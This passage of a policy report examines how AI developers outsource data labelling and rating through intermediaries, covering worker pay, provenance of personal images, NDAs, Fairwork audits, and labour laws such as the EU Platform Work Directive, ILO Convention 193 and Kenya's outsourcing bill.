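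An AI rater can reproduce the shared mistakes of the people whose feedback trained it, even though it doesn't get tired or fear having its work rejected. As AI takes over the easy comparisons, developers will have more to gain from keeping skilled raters and letting them ask questions.

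## What subcontracting hides from developers, auditors and the public

A developer can check whether its raters are distressed, rushed or making the same mistakes only if it knows who they are and how they work. When it buys their feedback through an intermediary, it may not know either. The workers often know even less about the developer, and outsiders who assess the finished model know the least.

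### One task, from Meta to a worker in Brazil

The Brazilian journalist Tatiana Dias managed to trace one task from end to end. Meta was buying fact-checks through Appen, and Brazilians judged posts and advertisements on subjects such as politics and the floods in the south of the country. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that they had about 90 seconds for each post. They earned $3.50 for each completed hour of 40 posts, about nine cents a post, and in many cases the money never arrived.

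Appen lists its projects under code names. A popular fact-checking project, probably this one, was called Uolo, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported the investigation. Appen's terms forbid workers to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups. Dias and a colleague joined such groups, but at first nobody would give them an interview. They learned the purpose of the work from internal documents. It was to build an automated system to "identify and match evidence with disinformation", according to Intercept Brazil's *Meta trains artificial intelligence in Brazil paying less than a dollar*.

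The table shows what each party could probably see. Some entries are inferences, because Meta and Appen declined to answer Dias's questions about the project.

| | Client's name | Purpose | Worker's pay | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Knew where the posts came from, but perhaps not how workers chose the labels |
| Appen | Yes | At least in outline | Yes | Knew which account sent each label |
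| Worker | Not from Appen | Not from Appen | Own pay only | Saw the posts and knew how they had chosen the label |
| Outside assessor | Only through reporters | Only through reporters | Only through reporters | No |

The workers were short of time and clear guidelines, so they often asked ChatGPT how to classify a post. Meta may not have known this. If Appen passed these labels on as human judgments, Meta was training its system partly on the output of another company's chatbot.

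Even managers at an intermediary may not know what the data is for. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a republished investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Two of them mention Somali. Will, who managed teams of Somali transcribers, knew that some of his projects were for military agencies but couldn't always find out how they would use the data. Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed recordings for Appen in a Kenyan refugee camp and never learned who the client was. Nothing proves that his recordings went to the US military, which has been fighting in Somalia since at least 2007, but he can't rule it out.

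### At least 30 suppliers for five companies

SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies, has published the best account so far of who supplies the largest developers. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries (Silva, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*). Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but many recruit workers worldwide.

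SOMO's researchers used only public sources, such as news reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications. The map therefore leaves out any supplier that nobody has mentioned in public, and may include some whose contracts have ended. It also can't show how much work each supplier does. The true number of suppliers is probably well above 30, since a business database lists almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI.

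Wangari and Vaidyanathan report in *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* that contracts with clients often limit what intermediaries can say, and that some intermediaries did not fully comply with legal requests for data about workers.

Cloud marketplaces make it easy to buy human labour without learning anything about the people who do it. A company that rents computing power from Amazon can order labelling through the same service. Amazon recommends labelling firms that it says it has screened for the quality of their reviews and for security, including whether employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon also checks pay or working conditions. Google offers human evaluation through Labelbox, a company it has invested in. Microsoft recommends labelling firms in its own marketplace and says it reviews the list periodically, but its criteria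 are unclear.

A hospital that buys labels this way might not know that the people doing the work earn less than the minimum wage. Amazon told SOMO that its supply chain standards, which require safe conditions and respect for workers, apply to all its suppliers. A customer would have to ask whether a particular labelling firm meets them.

### Selfies, children's videos and identity documents

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who supplied it and what they agreed to. It matters most when people sell images of themselves or their families. Selfies and videos of identity cards have become the main source of revenue at the platform Clickworker, according to AlgorithmWatch's *A dollar for your face*. Workers earn 3 to 5 euros for a set of selfies.

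Dias found one project that required ten photographs and ten short videos of documents such as passports, driving licences and gun licences. It paid Americans $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. The job post did not name the client or explain what would happen to the images. Another project, on the platform Telus, paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage.

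In 2024, workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico could sell images of children up to the age of 17. Ten videos of a child kicking a ball or blowing out candles earned $2 to $20. Intercept Brazil's *How the artificial intelligence industry profits from an unprotected digital working class* reports that Appen paid $20 and did not tell workers what would happen to the videos. Appen did not answer questions about the clients, the purpose or data privacy.

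These projects may have had harmless purposes. Software that spots forged passports needs pictures of real ones, and a car's camera has to recognise children. But the passport images would also be useful to a forger, and identity theft is hardly less harmful to a Mexican than to an American. Workers have to judge the risk without knowing who is buying. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes a 2024 investigation which found that workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped build facial recognition systems used to suppress dissent in Russia. They had uploaded photographs and drawn boxes around people in security footage.

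A developer that buys ten thousand videos of children can't tell from the files whether a parent agreed to each one. The platform may have a record of who uploaded them, but the record doesn't show that the uploader was a parent, and it may never reach the developer. A Kenyan court could order Worldcoin to delete people's iris scans because the companies holding them were known. Someone who sold a video of her passport through a platform can ask the platform to delete it, but she doesn't know who else has a copy.

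### Why workers rarely report problems

Data workers are often the first people to see a chatbot's harmful answer, a customer's private footage or an instruction that will produce bad labels. Most have signed a non-disclosure agreement, many can lose their work within days, and few have direct contact with the developer.

Researchers from the labour rights group Equidem tried to interview data workers and content moderators about their conditions. In Colombia 75 of the 105 people they approached declined, and in Kenya 68 of 110. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that union leaders and organisers blamed non-disclosure agreements. Some people would have declined anyway, but the agreements clearly frighten many workers. One Kenyan labeller said he couldn't even talk to his family about the job. Oskarina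 Fuentes, the Venezuelan annotator in Colombia, told Rojas that her agreement barred her from naming the company that she says failed to pay her.

Short contracts also discourage workers from speaking up. Workers at Sama told Fairwork that they could lose their next contract if they complained. In 2025 Sama promised not to consider complaints when deciding whether to renew contracts, but its managers reportedly searched for the source of the smart-glasses disclosure in 2026.

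Some confidentiality is necessary to protect users whose conversations or videos workers see. But a confidentiality agreement can forbid a worker to share a user's secrets with friends and still let her report a problem to the developer, a regulator or a doctor. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee want to limit the agreements to proprietary data, so that workers can talk about their working conditions. Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning against what 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* calls "draconian" agreements.

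Scale AI told Rojas that it offers an anonymous support hotline, warns workers about sensitive material and lets them stop a task at any time. Such warnings vary across the industry. *Locating Risk*, a 2025 study of content work, describes how task designers warn crowdworkers about a task's dangers as ad hoc and structurally unsupported. A support line also can't replace a way for workers to tell the developer's engineers that something is wrong with the model. The IBM group that could message the researchers got better results, which suggests, though it hardly proves, that developers lose useful information when workers can't reach them.

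Without safe channels for reporting problems, the public mostly learns about them from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses internal documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Some of the conversations contained sensitive personal information.

Meanwhile, platforms can collect a lot of information about their workers. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe over screen monitoring and identity checks on Scale's platform Outlier, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Scale rejected the allegations and said contributors agree to these practices. No regulator has ruled on the complaints yet.

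### What outsiders can check about a model

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of what developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 items, 12 of which concern how a company acquired its data. One covers how the people who produced the largest new datasets are paid, where they live and what labour protections they have.

IBM disclosed enough to satisfy all 12 data items, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer seven. Google and Meta satisfied four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI satisfied none. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so some companies may have disclosed more since.

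These scores measure openness, so a company could earn full marks while treating its workers badly. But subcontracting is a poor excuse for not disclosing information, because Wan and colleagues generally give credit to a developer that admits it lacks some information and names the supplier that has it. A developer that doesn't know what its raters earn could therefore score a point by saying so and naming the outsourcing firm.

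Outsiders can test a model's behaviour without any of this information. They can measure, for example, whether it gives too much sympathy and too little practical help. But they can't tell whether the cause was distressed raters, unclear instructions or something else, so they can't say what the developer should fix. They also can't confirm a developer's claim that nurses in Canada checked its medical answers. Even the developer's own records may be wrong, because some workers use rented accounts.

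Publishing the instructions given to raters would reveal what a developer is working on, and publishing lists of workers could expose them to harassment. An independent auditor could avoid both problems by examining contracts, payroll and instructions in confidence and publishing only the conclusions.

### Fairwork's assessments of Sama

Fairwork comes closest to this kind of audit. It awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its researchers read company policies, question managers and interview workers, and they award a point only when they find enough evidence.

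Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African offices in 2023. Workers described unpaid overtime, very short contracts, sexual harassment and a "culture of fear", and at first Sama met none of the standards. After Sama made 24 changes and promises, *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) gave it 5 out of 10. Fairwork (2025) lowered the score to 3 in a second assessment.

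| | 2023, at first | 2023, after changes | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for some promises, but in 2025 it counted only existing policies and promises that had led to real improvements. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that conditions had become worse. Fairwork couldn't confirm that Sama had kept seven of its original 24 promises.

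Sama had stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software, matched the length of contracts to the length of projects and adopted a policy that recognises the right to join a union. During the second assessment it made or promised 22 more changes. It raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings a month (about $238), roughly what Grace earned after more than ten years there. But Sama lost the point for a living wage because its calculation left out the cost of feeding workers' dependants. It also still "benched" people without pay between contracts.

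Sama did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey its whole workforce for the second assessment. The researchers instead interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and social media, a method that may have attracted people with complaints. Assessors who need a company's permission to visit sites or survey workers can't easily check conditions the company wants to hide.

### Ratings of crowdwork platforms

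In Fairwork's 2025 ratings of 16 crowdwork platforms, the translation company Translated and two freelance platforms, ComeUp and Elharefa, got the top score of 8 out of 10. Prolific, which many academic researchers use, scored 5, Appen 3, Remotasks 2 and Clickworker 1. Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers scored 0, which means Fairwork found too little evidence to award any points, not that it proved they broke every standard.

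Some platforms have changed in response to the ratings. They made 56 changes after the previous report in 2023, compared with 17 in the round before. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 point to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service. Better terms help workers if the platform enforces them, but rewriting a policy is easier than making sure every client pays. Fairwork checked the platforms' claims against its survey of workers, but the sample was not representative.

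Companies can dispute a low score or ignore it. Scale told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas". Appen said it had since introduced rates that guarantee at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage.

Fairwork now also offers certification to companies that buy data work. It maps a buyer's suppliers, interviews workers, agrees on improvements and returns after one or two years to check whether they were made. This could achieve more than rating suppliers, because the buyer has the most influence over price and deadlines. But the scheme is voluntary, and companies with the worst suppliers have the least reason to join.

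### Developers' rules for their suppliers

Several developers set rules for the companies that hire data workers. Anthropic has a minimum of $16 an hour for labellers, and told Rojas that it also has rules on the wellbeing of people who see sensitive content. OpenAI says it requires fair compensation and safe workplaces, and acts when a contractor breaks the rules. Google says it has a code of conduct and carries out regular audits. Microsoft has assessed the human rights risks in its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions.

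In each case the developer or someone it chooses does the checking. Silva argues that outsiders can hardly judge whether the rules work, because they know so little about the suppliers and their workers.

Anthropic's minimum is the easiest of these rules to test because it is a number, but its effect depends on which hours count. Eight hours of unpaid waiting on top of 29 paid hours would reduce $16 an hour to about $12.50. The rule also gives a dishonest contractor a strong motive to cheat. A contractor that charged Anthropic $16 an hour for labour but passed the work to a subcontractor paying $5 would keep an extra $1.1 million on 100,000 hours. Anthropic could detect this by comparing its invoices with workers' payment records, or by asking the workers.

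### Karya's promise of better pay

Karya, an Indian data supplier that former Microsoft researchers launched in 2021, promises workers better terms. According to *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024), it pays rural Indians 20 times the minimum wage, plus royalties, and gives them ownership of their data. They say it has offered training to more than 20,000 workers.

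Okolo and Tano cite no independent check of these figures, and one of their sources is a post by Karya. The claim that Karya pays twenty times the minimum wage is also hard to interpret. A tailor at Pearl Global earned 89 rupees an hour, and twenty times that would be about 1,780 rupees, or roughly $19, so Karya is probably comparing its pay with a much lower rural minimum. Okolo and Tano also don't say how many hours of work each person gets, and an afternoon's work at twenty times the minimum wage would help but wouldn't support a family.

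Royalties could also create a useful record, because a company that pays someone each time a client buys her recording has to keep track of who made it and who bought it. That record is missing when workers sell selfies to unnamed clients.

### Do better terms survive price competition?

A supplier that raises pay on its own risks losing its clients. A single large client can account for 14 to 48 percent of a supplier's revenue, while the client usually has several other suppliers. Google, which had provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, ended its contract with the company in 2024. About a year earlier, American workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour.

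Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to "new suppliers". The raise may have played a part, but the timing alone can't show that. Without knowing who the new suppliers were, outsiders can't tell whether the work went to less protected people.

Clients can leave for reasons unrelated to pay. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it was buying 49 percent of Scale, Google cut ties with the company, reportedly to keep its plans from a competitor. A month later Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontracted workers. Sama's promise to match contracts to projects also gave its workers little security when Meta ended the project.

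Suppliers have more bargaining power when they sell something rare. A client may accept Karya's royalties if it needs recordings in a language few other companies can supply, but one that wants boxes drawn around cars can choose from dozens of cheaper firms.

A minimum pay rate that a developer sets for all its suppliers should survive better, because no supplier can win the contract by paying less, as long as someone checks. Poor countries may lose some jobs, though, because the minimum removes most of the saving from hiring there. The developer also still has competitors that pay less. Paying $16 an hour instead of $3 for a million hours of work a year costs an extra $13 million, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford more easily than a start-up buying its first dataset. Anthropic could also lower or drop the minimum at any time.

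## Which laws could stop work from moving to escape them

A developer can drop a voluntary pay rule whenever it likes, but not a law. Most labour law, however, applies only where people do the work, so a company can often escape it by moving the work. Whether this succeeds depends on whom the law binds and whether its duties depend on where the work is done or on where the company has its headquarters and customers.

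| Who is bound | Example | Position in December 2026 | Does moving the work escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local employer | Kenyan employment law | In force | Yes, for future work |
| Platform | EU Platform Work Directive | National law in four of 27 countries | Yes, if the work leaves the EU |
| Platform | ILO Convention 193 | Adopted but not in force | Yes, if the new country hasn't ratified it |
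| Foreign client, through the place of work | Kenyan lawsuits against Meta | No final judgment | Yes, for future work |
| Client or parent company, through its home or its sales | French vigilance law, EU due diligence directive | French law in force, EU duties due in 2029 | No |
| Seller of the AI system | EU AI Act | Partly in force, with no rules on data workers' conditions | No, but there is nothing to escape |

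In the simple model with invented countries A and B, the contract went to B when only A enforced its law, because labels were then cheaper in B. Suppose instead that the client's home country makes the client pay for the same protections wherever it buys labels. A label then costs 9 cents in A and (1.90 + 1.00 + 0.60) / 32 = 10.9 cents in B. The contract stays in A, and the workers there keep their jobs and their protection unless the client buys fewer labels.

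### The EU directive on platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, targets platforms that wrongly treat their workers as self-employed. Its main device is a rebuttable presumption of employment, which Philipp Dunkel's commentary *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026) explains. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

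The directive covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It therefore applies to an American platform with workers in Portugal, but the platform could avoid it by closing those workers' accounts and recruiting more workers in Brazil.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the others were debating bills, and France was still drafting one (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it, so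 an annotator on Outlier in Germany can't yet rely on the new presumption.

The delay does make the new law's effect easier to test. If annotation platforms cut recruitment in Slovakia but not in neighbouring countries that are still debating their bills, the law will be a likely cause.

### The ILO's new treaty

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 it adopted Convention 193, its first treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain, Argentina and Bangladesh abstained. The delegates ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance.

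The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) protects self-employed workers as well as employees. Vogt, of the Solidarity Center, an American labour rights organisation, considers this the treaty's main strength, because a platform can't avoid the treaty entirely by relabelling workers as self-employed in their contracts. Countries that ratify it must make sure that workers are paid what they are owed, in full and on time. They must also give workers a way to get a written explanation when they lose work because of an automated decision, and let them withdraw from work that seriously endangers their health. De Stefano, a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks the right to withdraw could protect an online worker exposed to harmful content (*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, 2026).

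The treaty's biggest gap is pay. It guarantees the minimum wage to employees but requires governments only to "give consideration" to extending it to the self-employed. Most annotators on platforms are nominally self-employed, so to qualify for the guarantee, they would have to show that they are really employees.

The treaty also does little to stop platforms from moving. It doesn't require governments to cooperate internationally, although Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, writes that they must and that platforms can't bypass the treaty by operating across borders. Each country's obligations cover only platforms, intermediaries and workers in its own territory, so a platform could close its accounts in a country that ratifies and open more in one that doesn't. Nothing in the treaty specifically requires the platform to give notice before leaving. The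 treaty might have helped Kenyans recover money they had earned on Remotasks, but it wouldn't have kept the platform open.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about the ILO convention's article on governing law. Under it, the law of the country where people do the work should "preferably" apply, taking the contract into account. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* calls this a loss for workers. De Stefano argues that a platform still can't use its contract to send a worker to a distant court, because another article guarantees easy access to a remedy. This reading is reasonable, but no court has tested it, and the word "preferably" gives workers only weak protection.

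It is also unclear how many employees of outsourcing firms the treaty covers. Human Rights Watch includes data labelling and content moderation, and an intermediary that supplies workers to a platform is clearly covered. But someone who moderates Facebook posts at an outsourcing firm in Accra may not count as a platform worker, because she would qualify only if Meta were a "digital labour platform" that organises her work using automated decisions. In *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), Equidem had asked negotiators to recognise such workers explicitly and to hold the client jointly accountable with the outsourcing firm. The final treaty leaves governments to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries.

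The treaty takes effect a year after two countries have registered their ratifications, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027.

### Due diligence laws for clients and parent companies

A due diligence law requires a company to look for serious harm in its supply chain, prevent or reduce it, and report what it has done. The duty still applies if the company moves the work to a supplier in another country.

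France has had such a law since 2017. It applies to very large French companies and covers their foreign subsidiaries and regular subcontractors. Teleperformance is French, so the law covers its moderators in Accra as it would in Nairobi. In 2019, the union federation UNI and the French legal group Sherpa formally demanded that Teleperformance meet its duties under the law. The lawyers for the Accra moderators have prepared their cases in Ghana, where the harm happened and the workers can more easily give evidence.

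The EU adopted its own due diligence directive in 2024, then narrowed and delayed it. After amendments in early 2026, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. Governments have until July 2028 to pass national laws, and companies must comply from July 2029. The amendments also dropped a common EU rule on civil liability, so whether workers can sue for damages will depend on each country's law.

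Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are easily large enough for the directive to apply to them. It covers services that go into a company's products, which should include annotation, although it doesn't mention data workers. A start-up that buys factory footage from India would usually be too small to be covered. Smaller developers could become the main buyers of the worst data work, and larger companies could later buy the data, the model or the start-up itself. The larger companies would still have some duty to check for harm, but it would be harder to trace.

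### The AI Act and international declarations

The EU AI Act could reach further, because it binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they trained them. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to manage annotation and labelling properly and to document their labelling procedures. But these duties don't apply until December 2027, and they concern the quality of the data, not the treatment of the people who produce it, so a company could comply with labour that cost it 45 cents an hour if the labels were accurate.

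Neither the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 nor the Paris AI summit statement of February 2025 mentions data workers, so neither would stop companies from moving data work to escape a country's laws. The Paris statement does discuss AI's effects on employment.

From December 2027, another EU law will ban products made with forced labour, wherever the work took place. It might cover cases like the Chinese students who had to label data to graduate, if authorities decide that the students were forced and that an AI model counts as a product. It would not help a Venezuelan who chose badly paid tasks because she had no better option.

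### Kenya's bill on outsourcing

In July 2026 the Global Fairness Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, published *Informality, Accountability, and Labor Rights for Data Workers in East Africa*. The report found that companies often classify data workers as independent contractors, which can leave them without the right to organise. Workers also reported unpaid labour, unstable bonuses and too little psychological support. The report calls for due diligence throughout the supply chain, because layers of contractors make it hard to hold anyone responsible.

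The report describes the misclassification as often intentional, which is plausible because contractors cost a company less than employees. But the published findings rest on workers' experiences, which are much better evidence of the violations than of the companies' motives.

Kenya's main proposal, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, would make the outsourcing firm responsible. Senate Majority Leader Aaron Cheruiyot introduced it in late 2024, two months after the Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, Kenyans.co.ke reported. Tech in Africa quotes a clause under which an outsourcing company "shall be liable for any claims made by an employee" about their contract. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that someone else benefited from the work.

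For an employee of a firm like Sama, this would close one gap, because her employer could no longer blame the client. Whether she could still sue the client is disputed. Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law* reports that workers who challenged the bill argue it puts liability solely on the outsourcing firm, even when the client provides the tools and manages the work. The quoted passage doesn't mention the client, so courts might disagree with them. But *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers* (Kihaki, 2024) describes the bill as an attempt to prevent lawsuits against technology companies, and Cheruiyot defended it as necessary for Kenya to compete globally.

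If the workers are right, the bill would weaken claims against Meta, the party best able to pay damages. An outsourcing firm that has lost its only large client may have little money left to pay them.

A commercial lawyer told TechCabal that the bill's rigid liability and its duty to provide "necessary tools" could deter large outsourcing firms (*Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*). Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, emphasises that the bill would formally recognise remote workers as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That could help people who now have no employment rights, but Frida Mwangi of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers said the clauses remained unclear and would create "a lot of loopholes".

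The bill isn't law. It reached its final reading in the Senate in August 2025, according to *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* by the parliamentary tracker Mzalendo. In June 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers because Parliament was still considering the bill. The bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly in July 2026, according to *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026), and no later vote has been reported. A different bill with the same name became law in December 2024, so readers may think this one has passed.

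### Why Kenya hesitates

Kenya is trying to attract outsourcing jobs. President William Ruto wants at least one million digital workers within five years, according to *Government's Plan to Create 1 Million Jobs*, from the Office of the President. On 30 June 2026, his cabinet approved a national outsourcing policy meant to attract international investors (The Star, 2026). The government advertises English-speaking workers, a convenient time zone and better digital infrastructure, according to Dawan Africa.

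Shadrack Mwadime, a senior government labour official, said the policy would provide a framework for both attracting these jobs and protecting workers, according to Kenya News Agency's *New policy targets 700,000 jobless youth*. But in October a Senate committee rejected a bill to regulate AI because its penalties and compliance rules might stifle local innovation, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*.

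A simple calculation shows what a poorer country risks by enforcing its law. Suppose it has 10,000 annotators who earn $200 a month, and enforcement gives each one another $40 in pay and benefits. Anyone who loses the job finds other work at $100 a month. If 1,000 jobs leave, the remaining workers gain $360,000 a month between them, and the others lose $100,000. Annotators as a group come out ahead until about 2,860 jobs have left. (All these numbers are invented.)

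A government may still hesitate well before that point. The people who lose their jobs aren't the ones who get the $40, and a closed office gets more news coverage than paid sick leave. A neighbouring country can also win jobs by enforcing its rules less strictly. If Kenya and Uganda both enforced the same rules, a client would gain nothing by moving between them, but each country would be tempted to wait for the other to start.

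Governments may overestimate the risk that enforcing their laws will drive work away, since Meta's annotation work stayed in Nairobi for years after the first court orders. But the risk is greater for a country without Kenya's trained workforce.

### How clothing brands were bound in Bangladesh

GIZ compares data work with the clothing industry, which has faced the same dilemma for longer. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It eventually had more than 200 member companies and covered about 1,600 factories.

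The Accord was a contract, not a statute, but unions could take a brand to arbitration and then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. The brands agreed to:

- have independent engineers inspect their suppliers and publish the results
- make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, for instance through loans or better prices
- stop buying from factories that refused to make them
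- keep ordering from their main suppliers in Bangladesh for at least two years, at roughly the previous volume, as long as this was commercially viable

The promise to keep ordering addressed the fear that safer factories would lose their customers. Unions also took two brands to arbitration in 2016, and one later settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

By 2018, factories had fixed more than four fifths of the hazards that inspectors first identified. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries and found that the garment workers' conditions improved after the disaster. This result reflects the combined effect of everything that changed at the time, including a higher minimum wage, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the Accord.

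The best experiment comes from a separate scheme of mostly North American brands. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau studied 84 factories, some chosen at random for stricter enforcement of a law on workplace safety committees. These factories complied better and became somewhat safer, with no sign that workers lost jobs or pay. The same may not hold for more expensive requirements, since enforcing a rule about committees costs much less than rebuilding a staircase.

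Bangladesh's clothing exports rose from about $21.5 billion in the year to June 2013 to $34.1 billion six years later. The Accord didn't destroy the industry, though exports might have grown faster without it. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, estimated that employment was more than a quarter lower than it would have been without the safety agreements. They used other countries for comparison, so the estimate depends on how well those countries represent a Bangladesh without the agreements. The effect of the agreements is also hard to separate from that of the minimum wage, which rose by more than 75 percent in late 2013. The effect on jobs is therefore still disputed, although the evidence that factories became safer is strong.

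The Accord did not stop brands from pushing down the prices they paid suppliers, which fell by 13 percent in the years after the collapse (Anner 2018, *Binding Power*). A similar agreement on counselling for content moderators could leave an outsourcing firm to fund the counselling out of its workers' wages.

### Why data work would be harder to bind

Annotation work can move faster than garment work. A clothing brand that leaves Bangladesh has to find factories with enough machines, trained sewers and a route to a port, while Remotasks left Kenya a few days after emailing its workers. A promise to keep ordering for two years would therefore help annotators even more than it helped garment workers, but developers would be more reluctant to make it because the tasks they need can change within months.

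Inspectors can find a locked fire exit by visiting a factory, but they can't easily visit thousands of homes where people do data work, and a building survey wouldn't detect psychological harm or unpaid waiting. The Accord's inspectors also knew which brands bought from which factories, while many data workers don't know who their client is. A data-work agreement would have to begin with developers naming their suppliers.

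Bangladesh was also one of the world's largest clothing exporters, so brands couldn't replace it quickly. Kenya doesn't have a comparable share of the annotation market, but its position in Swahili moderation is stronger, so an agreement like the Accord could probably work best there.

### Regional standards

Du and Okolo want bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to adopt binding rules for data work. They call the current separate lawsuits and investigations a "whack-a-mole approach" because stopping one abuse does little to prevent the next.

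A regional standard would work best for jobs that require a language spoken in the region. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda enforced the same rules, a client that needed Swahili speakers would have few other places to go, but one that needed boxes drawn around cars in images could go to the Philippines. East African rules wouldn't have covered Accra, so preventing a move like Meta's would have taken an agreement across much of Africa.

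Countries would also have to enforce the standard equally, or the work would move to the least strict country. The EU can take a member state to court for ignoring a directive, yet 23 of its 27 members missed the deadline for the directive on platform work. The African Union has much weaker powers over its members, so common rules there could easily go unenforced.

### Liability for the buyer

If AI developers were jointly liable with the outsourcing firms they hire, a worker could claim unpaid wages or damages from either. This would put the duty on the party with the most money and the most control over prices and deadlines, and give developers a reason to choose decent suppliers. To stop developers from escaping liability by moving the work, their home country or a country where they sell their products has to impose it. A Kenyan law of this kind can secure compensation for past harm,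 but a developer can avoid future claims by leaving Kenya.

The objection about cost is serious. In the example of countries A and B, full protection makes A's labels 50 percent more expensive. A client could respond by ordering fewer labels or by having an AI model produce them. It might also decide that the safest way to avoid liability is to leave poor countries and hire in Poland or the United States. The work would then move toward better-protected people, but workers in countries such as Kenya would lose their income.

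A developer that is liable only for abuses it knew about has a reason not to ask questions, while one that is liable for every abuse, no matter what it did, has a reason to avoid risky places. A duty to make reasonable checks, pay for repairs and stay while the supplier makes them is a better compromise, and it is close to what the Accord required.

### Conditions on selling AI systems

A large market such as the EU could require anyone who sells an AI system there to show that the people who produced its data received basic protection. The rule would apply to American developers, Chinese developers and small start-ups, whether the workers were in Nairobi or Karur, so a company could avoid it only by not selling in that market.

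Governments of poorer countries have long suspected that such conditions are protectionist. At a World Trade Organization meeting in Singapore in 1996, ministers agreed that labour standards must not be used to take away low-wage countries' advantage. The concern is reasonable, because if the EU required $15 an hour everywhere, European annotators would face much less competition and many Kenyans would lose their work. A requirement to pay the local minimum wage would be easier to defend, but it would have done almost nothing for Venezuelans.

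Compliance is also hard to prove, because a model may learn from thousands of datasets, some of them years old or downloaded for free, and a false payroll record is easy to attach to a file. A sensible law would start with new data that the seller paid for, require the names of the main suppliers, and let an auditor contact workers directly.

It could also begin with protections that don't depend on the local price of labour, such as payment for all accepted work, notice before an account or office closes, and freedom to report abuse. These address much of what went wrong in the documented cases, and they are fairly cheap. Giving a month's pay to someone who loses a job after a year adds about 8 percent to the wage bill, and under a market-access law a company would owe that pay wherever it moved the work.
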